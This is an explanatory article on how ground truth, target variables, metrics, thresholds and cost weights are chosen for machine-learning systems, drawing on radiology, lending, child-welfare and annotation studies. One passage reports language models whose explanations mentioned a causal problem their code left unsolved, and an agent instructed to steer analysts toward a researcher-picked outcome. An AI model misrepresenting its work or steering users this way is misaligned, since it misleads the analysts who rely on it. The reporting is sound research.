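# Choosing the ground truth, the success metric and the cost weights of a machine-learning system

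## What labels, metrics and cost weights decide

Supervised machine learning builds a predictor from past cases with recorded answers. A program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers for those cases come close to the recorded ones. Spam filters, credit scores and many tools that analyze medical images are built this way. People choose which answers to record, how to score a wrong prediction, and how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm. The program receives these choices only as numbers. A model can match those numbers very well and still fail to do what its developer wanted, and in that case better training on the same numbers will not help.

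### A model that flags X-rays

Suppose a model flags chest X-rays that may show a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, for a doctor to check. Its inputs, or features, are the brightness values of the pixels. The target variable is the recorded quantity that the model has to predict, here "effusion" or "no effusion". A label is the value of the target variable for one X-ray. For X-rays, a radiologist usually supplies the labels by reading each image and writing down an opinion.

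Training also needs a loss function, which measures how bad a wrong prediction is. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) defines it as a function that takes a prediction and a true value and returns a number. The simplest loss is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. Models that output probabilities usually train on a smoother loss, such as the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "effusion", the loss is 0.11 when the model gave it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when the model gave it 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over all the training films.

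The finished model gives each new film a score between 0 and 1. This score can safely be read as a predicted probability only if the model has good calibration, meaning, for example, that about 20 in every 100 films with a score of 0.2 show an effusion. To turn the score into a decision, the system needs a decision threshold, a value above which it flags the film. The flag must then lead to an action, such as moving the film to the top of the doctor's queue. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), gives prediction, decision and action separate headings. The separation is useful in practice because a software company may be responsible for the prediction while a hospital is responsible for the action.

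### One model at three thresholds

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a film with an effusion that the model flags, and a false negative is one it misses. A false positive is a clear film that the model flags, and a true negative is one it doesn't flag. A confusion matrix is a table that counts each outcome.

Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, supply a real one. They ran an existing detector over a year of chest X-rays from a university hospital, and a radiologist read a random 200 of the outpatient films as a check. The radiologist found effusions in 47 of the 200. With the threshold at the vendor's default of 0.145, the percentages in the study correspond to these counts:

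| | Radiologist: effusion | Radiologist: no effusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the film** | 22 true positives | 3 false positives |
| **Model does not flag it** | 25 false negatives | 150 true negatives |

Most of the usual measures are ratios of counts in this table. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers often call recall, is the share of real effusions that the model flags, 22 of 47 (46.8%). Specificity is the share of clear films that it does not flag, 150 of 153. Accuracy is the share of all films that it gets right, 172 of 200.

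Rudolph and colleagues then moved the threshold and changed nothing else. Nobody retrained the model, and every film kept the score it already had.

| Threshold | Effusions found | Effusions missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 22 | 25 | 3 | 46.8% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.033 | 30 | 17 | 18 | 63.8% | 88.2% | 82.5% |
| 0.009 | 41 | 6 | 47 | 87.2% | 69.3% | 73.5% |

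At the default threshold, the tool misses more than half of the effusions. At the lowest threshold, it misses about one in eight, but the number of flags across the hospital's 3,619 outpatient films for the year rises from 385 to 1,592. These miss rates are imprecise because the sample has only 47 effusions (the 95% interval for the default sensitivity runs from 32.5% to 61.1%). The direction of the change does not depend on the sample, since lowering a threshold can only add flags.

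Accuracy falls at every step down the table. It weights a missed effusion and a false alarm equally. Lowering the threshold from 0.145 to 0.009 catches 19 more effusions and adds 44 false alarms, or about 2.3 for each extra effusion caught. Anyone who thinks a missed effusion is worse than three false alarms should prefer the lowest threshold to the default, even though accuracy is 12.5 percentage points lower.

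The same counts also show why calibration matters. Of the 40 films that scored between 0.009 and 0.033, 11 had an effusion. If the scores were calibrated, about one would have. The scores put films in a useful order, but a doctor who read 0.03 as a three per cent chance of effusion would greatly underestimate the risk.

### The construct and its proxy

The hospital wants to know whether the patient has fluid around the lung that should be treated. That target is the construct, and often nobody can observe it directly. The radiologist's reading, which we have treated as the truth so far, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct.

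Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. For an X-ray, the measure and the construct are probably close, but in other fields the gap is wide. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants a model to find "good" sales staff. No data records who is "good", so the employer settles for sales figures, and the model ends up predicting sales. Health systems have similarly used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient is.

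Some gaps between a label and what it stands for are random and partly average out over many cases. Label bias is a systematic gap, often larger for some groups than for others. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests, which police and courts have used as a proxy for crime although arrest records give a racially skewed picture of who commits it. A model trained on arrests reproduces the skew. The test labels usually come from the same process, so the test score measures how well the model predicts arrests, and detecting the error requires evidence from outside that process.

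### Where value judgements enter

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting an uncertain conclusion. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) applies the idea to machine learning, arguing that how much each type of error matters is an ethical, political and social question that no purely scientific criterion, such as accuracy, can settle. In a working system, this question comes up in choosing the ground truth, the success metric and the cost weights.

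The choice of cutoff can change **the labels** even when the readers' opinions stay the same. For Rudolph and colleagues, radiologists rated each finding in a second set of films on a scale from 0 (no suspicion) through "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" to 4 (certain). To score the model, the team converted these ratings to positive or negative using four different cutoffs. Under the strictest, a finding counted as positive only if the reader was certain. Under the loosest, which the team used for its main results, every rating from "unlikely" up counted as positive.

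Older datasets hide decisions of this kind. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a popular collection of mushroom data with the labels "edible" and "poisonous". Its compiler labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and kept no record of which they were. That caution is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but putting it in the labels builds the cost of an error into what looks like a fact. A developer who later adds a heavy penalty for missed poisonous mushrooms will count the same caution twice without knowing it.

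The choice of **the loss or the metric** also determines which errors count and for how much. The loss function steers training, while the metric is the score people use to compare finished models, and the two need not agree. A metric can hide how serious the errors are, as in a Danish study described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). Louis Plesner and colleagues took 1,961 chest X-rays, of which 1,231 were "remarkable", meaning that they showed something worth reporting. The hospitals' own radiology reports had missed 158 of these. The researchers set an AI tool to miss the same number, so the tool and the reports had identical sensitivity. A radiologist who did not know which side had made which mistake graded the misses, and the tool's were on average more serious for the patient.

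The remaining point is **the rule that turns a prediction into an action**. Plesner and colleagues considered a tool that would issue normal reports without a doctor looking at the film, so they tried thresholds that keep sensitivity at 98% or higher. At 98% sensitivity, the tool correctly clears 52.7% of the unremarkable films (about 385 of 730) and misses around 25 remarkable ones. At 99.9%, it clears 24.5% (about 179) and misses about one. Many more misses would be acceptable if the tool only reordered a doctor's queue, since the doctor would still read every film.

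A rule for picking a threshold can depend on a judgment about how to weigh errors. Rudolph and colleagues kept lowering their threshold until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would have raised the alert rate by more than one percentage point. This rule gives a threshold of 0.009 for outpatient films and 0.033 for inpatient films. The team's own experts chose the one-for-one exchange rate by consensus, and a hospital with fewer radiologists could reasonably choose another. Hardt and Recht show that the best threshold follows from the losses a person assigns to the four cells of the confusion matrix. A cost matrix is a table of these losses, and a cost weight is the number in it that sets how much one kind of error counts relative to another.

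Considering these choices separately makes a fault easier to find, because changing one rarely fixes a problem with another. If the labels record arrests, for example, moving the threshold changes how many people the system flags, but the system still flags them for their likelihood of arrest.

### The term "ground truth"

Machine-learning practitioners call the labels they treat as correct, in training or in scoring, the ground truth. The phrase came from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traced it to American military reconnaissance papers of early 1964. One of them defines it in a footnote as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another includes weather reports, airport logs and flash photographs of the target under the term. Civilian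 researchers were using the phrase in print by 1965, and NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) covers a meeting devoted to ground truth.

The term "ground truth" fits fairly well in that setting, where an aircraft records a patch of colour and somebody walks into the field and sees that it is corn. But Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term had already fallen out of favour. Field workers made mistakes too, and a two-hour gap between the flight and the surface reading was enough to matter for water temperature. Hoffer preferred "surface observations". Woodhouse similarly objects that a measurement on the ground also has its own error. Measurement theory has a more modest term, "accepted reference value".

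Machine learning uses the phrase "ground truth" without requiring anyone to check the facts in the field. According to Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020), in *Ground truth to fake geographies*, the phrase now means whatever outcomes the developer supplies for the model to match, "obtained by any means". Often a person produces them by looking at the same image that the model receives. *The problem with the ‘truth’* discusses this for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. A model trained on a radiologist's labels for MRI scans may learn to repeat that radiologist's opinion. Surgery, the traditional standard for the diagnosis, also has known limits, so there is no undisputed answer to check the opinion against.

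Administrative records have a different weakness because they were made for another purpose. Högberg and colleagues note that two hospitals may use the same diagnostic label somewhat differently for purely organisational reasons. For some cases, no record could exist. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma, nobody will learn whether that patient would have woken. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of recovery after cardiac arrest, compared several equally defensible ways of filling in these unknown labels. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes but gave drastically different predictions for patients with unknown outcomes.

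According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, the 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard". Under the updated checklist, researchers should also report who the annotators were and how far they agreed with one another and with their own repeat annotations. "Ground truth" remains the common term elsewhere, and it does little harm if readers take it to mean "the labels that somebody decided to treat as correct".

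### The order of the choices

A developer meets the choices in roughly this order, and each one limits those that come after it:

1. What to predict, given that the construct itself may be out of reach.
2. Who or what supplies the labels, and what to do when labellers disagree.
3. How to test whether the labels measure the construct.
4. What each kind of error costs, and which decision rule follows from those costs.
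5. Who sets the cost weights, and on what evidence.
6. Which metric judges the finished model.
7. What to do about the things that the metric leaves out.

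## Turning a goal into something a model can predict

Organisations usually start a machine-learning project with a goal and then have to find something a model could predict that would serve it. Passi and Barocas studied this process at a company they call CarCorp. One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist for its parent firm. CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. The trade calls these people "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

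The staff first had to agree on what made a lead good. Some looked to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer would finance the person, so the task became matching people to dealers. A model for this needed records of dealers' past decisions, and few dealers shared them. The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in lending. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Business analysts then said that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan, so the team chose to predict whether a person's score was above 500. Too many leads fell in the range 476–525, which includes scores on both sides of that threshold. The best model did slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project.

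Each change made sense given the data, but the last target would have treated people quite differently from the first. Under the matching version, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the 500 cutoff, CarCorp would have sent dealers nobody with a score below 500, even if some dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the matching version was fairer, since a model trained on dealers' past decisions would also learn the dealers' biases. The team never explicitly debated the ethics of either version. Afterwards, a business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of distinguishing between kinds of low credit score, a very different problem from deciding what makes a good lead.

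### A procedure in six steps

A developer can go through the same process more deliberately:

1. Name the decision that the prediction will inform.
2. Name the construct in ordinary words, before looking at what the data contain.
3. List the outcomes that somebody has actually recorded.
4. Build candidate proxies from those outcomes, singly or in combination.
5. Compare the candidates, both on how well they match the construct and on how well a model can predict them.
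6. Stop if none of them will do.

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave data scientists an exercise that shows how the steps work. The decision is which emergency department patients should get extra resources, and the construct is "medical acuity", roughly how seriously ill a patient is. The hospital's records contain five outcomes to choose from: admission to hospital, a return to the emergency department within three days, death in hospital, a 12-hour stay, and admission to intensive care within 12 hours.

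None of these outcomes is the same as acuity. One participant objected to length of stay because a patient may spend 12 hours in a crowded or understaffed department without being very ill. Death in hospital is a surer sign of severe illness, but it leaves out patients who survived because they were treated promptly, and triage exists to find those patients.

Developers often skip the comparison in step 5. They pick one reasonable proxy and treat it as if it were the ideal target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls this approach brittle because the results can depend heavily on which proxy they picked.

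Step 6 is less unusual than it may sound. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed academic, civil-society and industry sources on why organisations drop AI projects or never start them. The reasons they list include being unable to measure the target variable and lacking ground truth. They point out that dropping a project can be a good result if the system would not have worked.

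### Why the decision comes first

The patients whom treatment saved are an example of a general problem, which is that people's decisions change the outcomes that are later recorded. Zhang and Coston call this "decision dependency" in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026). In one of their settings, a child-welfare hotline worker decides whether to send a report about a child for investigation. Harm to the child can't be observed directly, so the proxy is a second report within six months. The worker needs to know the risk if nobody steps in, but the records show what happened after earlier workers had decided whether to send reports for investigation.

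In symbols, let X be the recorded features of a case, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome the child would have had without an investigation. The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without an investigation for a child with those features. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X] instead. Invented numbers for two groups of children show how far apart the two can be:

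| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Second report if nobody investigates | 50% | 30% |
| Second report after an investigation | 20% | 20% |
| Share investigated in the past | 80% | 10% |
| Second reports in the records | 26% | 29% |

The last row is a weighted average of the first two (for group A, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%). A model that fits these records perfectly will rank group B as riskier, although group A is in far more danger without help. Group A looks safer because earlier workers investigated most of its cases and the investigations worked.

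The remedy is to train only on cases that nobody investigated, which recovers the 50% and the 30%. This requires that, among children with the same recorded features, the choice to investigate is unrelated to how the child would have fared without it. It also requires some uninvestigated children of every kind the model will make predictions about. The first assumption fails if workers investigated because they heard something alarming on the phone that never reached the database. The uninvestigated children would then be safer than investigated children with the same recorded features, and the model would underestimate the risk for those who were investigated.

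Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code, and Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on it. When the prompt gave no hint about the problem, the six models they tested in August 2026 never produced a suitable procedure for the child-welfare or healthcare data. Five newer models, tested in September, produced one in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. For a job-training dataset, they produced one in 78% of responses, possibly because the dataset is famous in the literature on causal inference. When the prompt described in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, the newer models got 448 of 450 responses right.

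Without that description, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not solve it in the code. A reader who checks only the explanation could easily miss this. Analysts also tend to follow an agent's suggestions. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had picked at random and instructed their agent to favour.

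### What data scientists weigh

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight from education and seven from healthcare, in late 2023. Each described a past project and then worked through an exercise like the emergency-department one. Across the interviews, five criteria for a target variable came up:

| Criterion | What the data scientist asks |
|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture the construct? |
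| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it well enough? |
| Simplicity | Can the team explain it and keep it running? |
| Portability | Will the same definition work in another school or clinic? |
| Resource requirements | What will it cost to set up and maintain? |

The other four criteria often conflict with validity. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool decided against a model with several outcomes, which might have been more valid, because the code was too unreliable to deploy across the country. A data scientist at a maths-tutoring company wanted more test scores to check models against, but would not have asked schools for more tests even if they had been willing, because testing takes up teaching time.

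The participants were much stricter about performance than about validity. Several had hard cutoffs for performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Nobody described a comparable cutoff for validity. The tutoring data scientist accepted "at least some confidence" in validity because the application was not high-stakes, and would have been stricter for something like university admissions.

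Adjusting the standards to the stakes is reasonable, but only the standard for validity changed, while the one for performance stayed fixed. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance is a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. But the AUC, like any test score, only measures how well the model predicts the proxy. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 can therefore reject a good target that is hard to predict and accept a poor one that is easy to predict.

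### Five ways to repair a target

When a target fell short on one of the criteria, the participants changed it. Guerdan and colleagues sort the changes into five strategies.

**Piggybacking** means adopting a target that others have already used. A participant working on university admissions proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. This saves time and makes results comparable, but it also copies any flaws in the target. The essay-scoring team borrowed a standard metric in the same way and got a model that almost never gave top marks.

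**Composing** combines several outcomes into one target. A participant who wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students fitted a regression that predicted grades from standardised test scores, then used the gap between actual and predicted grades as the measure. If students with a certain test score have an average grade of 3.4, a student with that score and a grade of 2.9 has a gap of −0.5, which counts as a poor work ethic. Some evidence supported the measure. In a class that the participant taught, students with low values were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions were also consistent with who stayed on and graduated. But the gap includes anything else that lowers grades relative to test scores, such as an evening job or a long illness.

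A composed target can also be hard to defend to colleagues. Another participant built a model that inferred student "engagement" from several outcomes. The engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it showed that their new feature had not helped, so the participant went back to single outcomes.

**Swapping** means replacing the outcome altogether, as CarCorp did when it moved from dealers' decisions to credit scores. A participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with cardiovascular disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The available blood markers suited this outcome better, but they were closely related to its definition, so a model might score well without predicting much about the patient's future. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method.

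**Bridging** replaces a measure that is hard to collect with one that is easy to collect, and checks the replacement wherever both exist. The tutoring company wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The data scientist trained a neural network to predict a student's test score from their clicks and answers in an early lesson, confirmed that it did reasonably well where scores existed, and then used it for everyone else. Bridging has the strongest built-in check of the five strategies, but the check applies to the other schools only if their students resemble those in the schools with scores.

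**Refining** keeps the outcome and adjusts its definition. A participant working with veterinary records had no mature coding system for animal diseases, and the vets could not say offhand which entries in the data indicated, for example, diabetes in a dog. The participant drafted a rule, went through the clinical notes with a vet to find animals it misclassified, and added conditions such as a white blood cell count. This took 20 to 30 rounds. The participant would accept about 10% of cases being mislabelled as long as the definition covered the main features of the disease.

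One project, which aimed to flag patients in a general clinic at risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the small intestine, ended without a usable target. The first model predicted test results with good accuracy. Then the data scientist realised that the patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor, while the model was meant for every patient at the clinic. The team could not have detected this problem from the accuracy figure, because the patients used to test the model had been selected in the same way. The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible, and dropped the project despite strong support within the organisation. The data scientist later came across case-control methods, a family of biostatistical techniques that fitted the team's data. Stopping was the right decision given what the team knew, but a biostatistician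 might have saved the project.

### An experiment with 55 candidate targets

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested whether performance figures cause people to settle for worse targets, which interviews cannot show. The participants were 48 university students who had taken at least a machine-learning course or tutorial. Each played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one task, they had to find students with mental health problems so that the office could offer therapy. In the other, they had to find students whose academic performance had dropped so that it could offer tutoring.

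Each task came with ten yes-or-no survey items as possible outcomes. For mental health, these ranged from "Frequently feel worried about mental health" to "Frequently washing hands". A participant could use one item or join two with "or", which gives 10 + 45 = 55 candidate targets. For any candidate, the software trained a model and displayed its sensitivity. It also computed a relevance score, using a language model to measure how similar the candidate's wording was to the goal's.

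The interface had four versions. The baseline gave no recommendations. The performance-first version ranked the candidates by sensitivity, and the relevance-first version ranked them by relevance score. In the Pareto version, the top candidates were those that no other candidate beat on one measure without losing on the other. Each participant used two versions, and 24 people used each one.

The table gives the differences between the final choices as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.8 is a large effect. The relevance score in the last column is based on the participants' judgements of which candidates were more relevant, instead of being computed.

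| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance (text similarity) | Relevance (participants' judgements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-first against relevance-first | 0.84 higher | 1.33 lower | 0.78 lower |
| Performance-first against Pareto | 1.13 higher | 1.34 lower | 0.84 lower |
| Baseline against relevance-first | higher, no g given | 1.14 lower | no significant difference reported |
| Baseline against Pareto | 0.84 higher | 1.16 lower | 0.75 lower (p = 0.066) |

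Without any steering, people using the baseline interface began, on average, with relevant candidates and moved towards ones that were easier to predict but less relevant. They did not seem to notice, since participants rated their final choices "moderately relevant" whichever interface they had used. One participant using the performance-first version described switching after seeing that other options had higher sensitivity, and then deciding that "there's a reason that this could be relevant".

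The text-similarity column probably overstates the effect. The relevance-first and Pareto interfaces displayed the same score that Guo and colleagues later used to grade the choices, so part of the gap may come from people using that score to choose. Text similarity can also miss a causal link between things described in different words. The participants' own judgements avoid the first problem. They still show fairly large harm from ranking by performance, but much weaker evidence that people drift without any ranking.

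The researchers also built the conflict between relevance and performance into the task by choosing survey items so that the relevant ones were harder to predict. For the academic task, they reused the mental health data under new names, giving the most relevant name to the least predictable outcome. The experiment can therefore show how people behave when relevance and performance conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur. Sensitivity was also a generous measure of performance because it ignores false alarms. The participants were students with at most 15 minutes per task, and Guo and colleagues accept that professionals with deeper knowledge of a field might be better at resisting a high score. The interviews give some reason to doubt this, since the participant who swapped heart disease for kidney function was a professional.

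### Planning the measure or making do

Social scientists traditionally define a construct, design a test or questionnaire to measure it, and only then collect data. Some researchers want machine learning to adopt a version of this called pre-registration, in which a team fixes its target and its other main choices before training any model, so that the target can't drift towards whatever is easy to predict. Guerdan and colleagues found such drift, which they call "standard erosion", in several of the projects they heard about. Participants in those projects weakened their validity standards to gain performance or simplicity.

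They nevertheless oppose strict pre-registration. Most teams cannot collect new data for their project and have to use records kept for another purpose. Guerdan and colleagues call this "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for building with whatever is at hand. Teams also find some good targets only by working with the data. The vets could not have written their definition of diabetes in advance, and the tutoring company would not have thought of using an early lesson as a reading test if it had been able to test every student.

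This is a good argument against settling the target on the first day, but weaker evidence that improvised targets turn out well. The fifteen participants came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own work, and the study did not compare their projects with ones planned from the top down. The coeliac project also supports planning, because someone found its flaw by asking which patients had test results and which patients the model would be used on. A team can ask that before it trains anything.

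Guerdan and colleagues propose a compromise in which the team sets a minimum standard for each criterion at the start and may then change the target as often as it likes, provided that every version meets all the minimums. If no version does, the team has a reason to stop that it agreed on before investing months in the project. Nobody has yet tested whether this works. The minimum for validity will be the hardest to set because it rarely reduces to a number like 0.7, but it can still be specific. An emergency department could rule out any target that rises when the department is short of staff, and could require that a target rank a set of past patients in roughly the order of acuity that senior doctors have already agreed on. The 12-hour stay would fail the first requirement however well a model predicted it.

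## Where the labels come from and what to do when labellers disagree

After choosing a target, a team needs its value for every training case. The sources of these values differ in price and speed, and the cheap ones tend to have the errors that are hardest to remove.

| Source | Cost | When the label arrives | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes, such as a biopsy or a repaid loan | High if somebody must follow cases up | Weeks to years later | Missing for some people, and altered by whatever was done in the meantime |
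| Administrative records | Low | Usually already on file | Follow the billing and coding habits of the office that made them |
| Expert judgement | High per case | Days to weeks | Experts differ, and those with the same training can share a mistake |
| Crowd workers, paid per task online | Low per label | Hours to days | Inattention, differing standards, an unrepresentative pool |
| Past decisions, such as who was hired | Almost nothing | Already on file | Repeat the biases of the people who decided |
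| User behaviour, such as clicks and ratings | Almost nothing | Seconds | People can click only on what they are shown, and may regret it |
| Other models | Very low | Seconds | Make the same mistake on every similar case |

In breast cancer screening, a biopsy gives strong evidence of whether a lump is malignant, but doctors take one only when something looks suspicious. For everyone else, the developer has to wait a year or more to see whether a cancer appears. A radiologist's opinion is much quicker to get, so many developers use that as the label.

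Clicks, past decisions and model outputs come in far larger numbers, but having more labels only helps against errors that vary from one label to the next. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Asking one language model five times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. Language models are also unreliable substitutes for a group of labellers who disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, prompted them to predict the vote count or to imitate individual annotators. Neither approach matched the annotators consistently better than asking for a plain yes or no.

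### Expert labels in a hospital

Expert judgement has the best reputation among the sources that provide labels quickly. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed a large American radiology department from January to November 2019 as it evaluated five image-reading tools. They observed 31 meetings and held 22 interviews with the managers involved, most of whom also practised as radiologists.

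| Tool | Reported score | Developer's labels | Hospital's labels in its pilot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Went forward |
| Brain tumour outline | 0.79 to 0.91 | Drawn by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Went forward |
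| Mammogram reading | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

The scores are AUCs, except for the brain tool, whose score measures how much two outlines overlap. All five tools disappointed the managers in the hospital's own pilots. Looking for reasons, the managers found that the radiologists had labelled cases for the mammogram tool without seeing the patients' earlier images, to keep the comparison with the model fair. In ordinary practice, radiologists would regard working without those images as malpractice.

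The managers then began to doubt their own labels. Neuroradiologists had several accepted ways to outline a tumour, each giving a different result, and nobody knew how often the hospital's bone-age readers agreed with one another or with their own earlier readings. A poor pilot result could therefore mean that the tool was poor, that the label was poor, or that two sound labels had been made to different standards, and the managers could not tell which from the pilots. For the breast tools, the hospital had mostly used weaker evidence in place of biopsies and long follow-up.

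The two tools whose developers had the strongest labels stalled, while three that relied on expert opinion went forward. The managers were weighing the harm of an error as well as accuracy. The triage tool only reordered a queue, and one manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it.

This was one department in 2019, and the tools are old. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) draws on it to advise examining a tool's ground truth before trusting its performance reports. The CLAIM checklist asks for agreement figures, which help with this. *KneeFS-Net* (2026), a model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays, had a weighted kappa of 0.80 against the consensus of three radiologists on 271 knees, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. In the same test,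 the radiologists averaged 0.85 with one another and the model averaged 0.78 with the individual radiologists, which makes the 0.80 easier to interpret.

### Labelling as measurement

Agreement figures show how much labellers differ but not why. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a reading from an imperfect instrument, much as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. Let Y<sub>ijt</sub> be the label that person i gives to case j on occasion t. In their framework, it depends on a shared answer μ<sub>j</sub> and four sources of variation:

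Y<sub>ijt</sub> ~ f(μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>, β<sub>j</sub>, ρ<sub>i</sub>, σ<sub>ijt</sub>)

| Component | Example | In training | In scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ<sub>ij</sub>, a person's own settled reading | Two people differ on whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and neither would change their mind | Keep the disagreement | Compare with the range of labels, or with a named group's labels |
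| β<sub>j</sub>, the difficulty of the case | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" | Clarify the instructions; use probability labels or give the case less weight | Report hard cases separately |
| ρ<sub>i</sub>, a person's standing tendency | Someone without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time | Train the labellers, or correct for each one's habits | Don't let one person supply all the test labels |
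| σ<sub>ijt</sub>, a momentary slip | A tired labeller gets an easy fact wrong, having got it right earlier | Shorten sessions; drop rushed answers | Treat it as noise that limits the score any model can reach |

If there is one right answer, δ<sub>ij</sub> is zero and the other three components are errors to reduce. If people can reasonably differ, δ<sub>ij</sub> is part of what the model should learn. You cannot tell from a single label which component produced it. Having the same person label a case more than once shows their slips, and having the same people label many of the same cases shows their habits.

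Chew and colleagues tried the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had each judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down why. Two months later, the same four people reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, and marked which ones made sense.

When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones. For a typical labeller, that means an error rate of about 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because an item counted as ambiguous if the labellers had accepted more than one answer for it. When Chew and colleagues instead counted only the labels that labellers later rejected as their own mistakes, the differences between items almost vanished,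 and labellers rejected slightly fewer of their labels on ambiguous items.

They conclude that the task is closer to many individual truths than to one shared truth, but a mixture of the two fits their numbers better. In a model of whether one person accepts another's label, the variance was 1.16 for differences in the judges' strictness, 0.94 for differences between items, and only 0.23 for the tendency of particular pairs to understand each other, which is the most direct sign of shared readings. Strictness may be a habit of marking rather than a different reading of the sentence, and four labellers are too few to estimate any of these variances precisely. The evidence for momentary slips is even weaker, because the two "occasions" in the analysis were two ways of scoring the same label.

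### Five labellers who split three to two

Suppose five people read a comment and three call it offensive. A model must give a probability p that the comment is offensive. If the target is q, the logarithmic loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. The table shows what each way of handling the split does to a model that answers 0.6 and to one that answers 0.95. It assumes that an expert would rule the comment "not offensive", and that the three and the two come from different groups.

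| Method | Target q | Loss at p = 0.6 | Loss at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Probability label | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Expert adjudication | 0 | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| Separate model, first group | 1 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Separate model, second group | 0 | 0.92 | 3.00 |

**Majority vote** rewards a model for being more confident than the panel was. The effect is milder over many comments because different panels can reach different majorities. If 60% of all possible labellers would call a certain kind of comment offensive, a random panel of five will have an "offensive" majority 68% of the time, and the model will learn a probability of roughly 0.68. With panels of 25, it would learn about 0.85, so hiring more labellers moves majority labels further from the real split.

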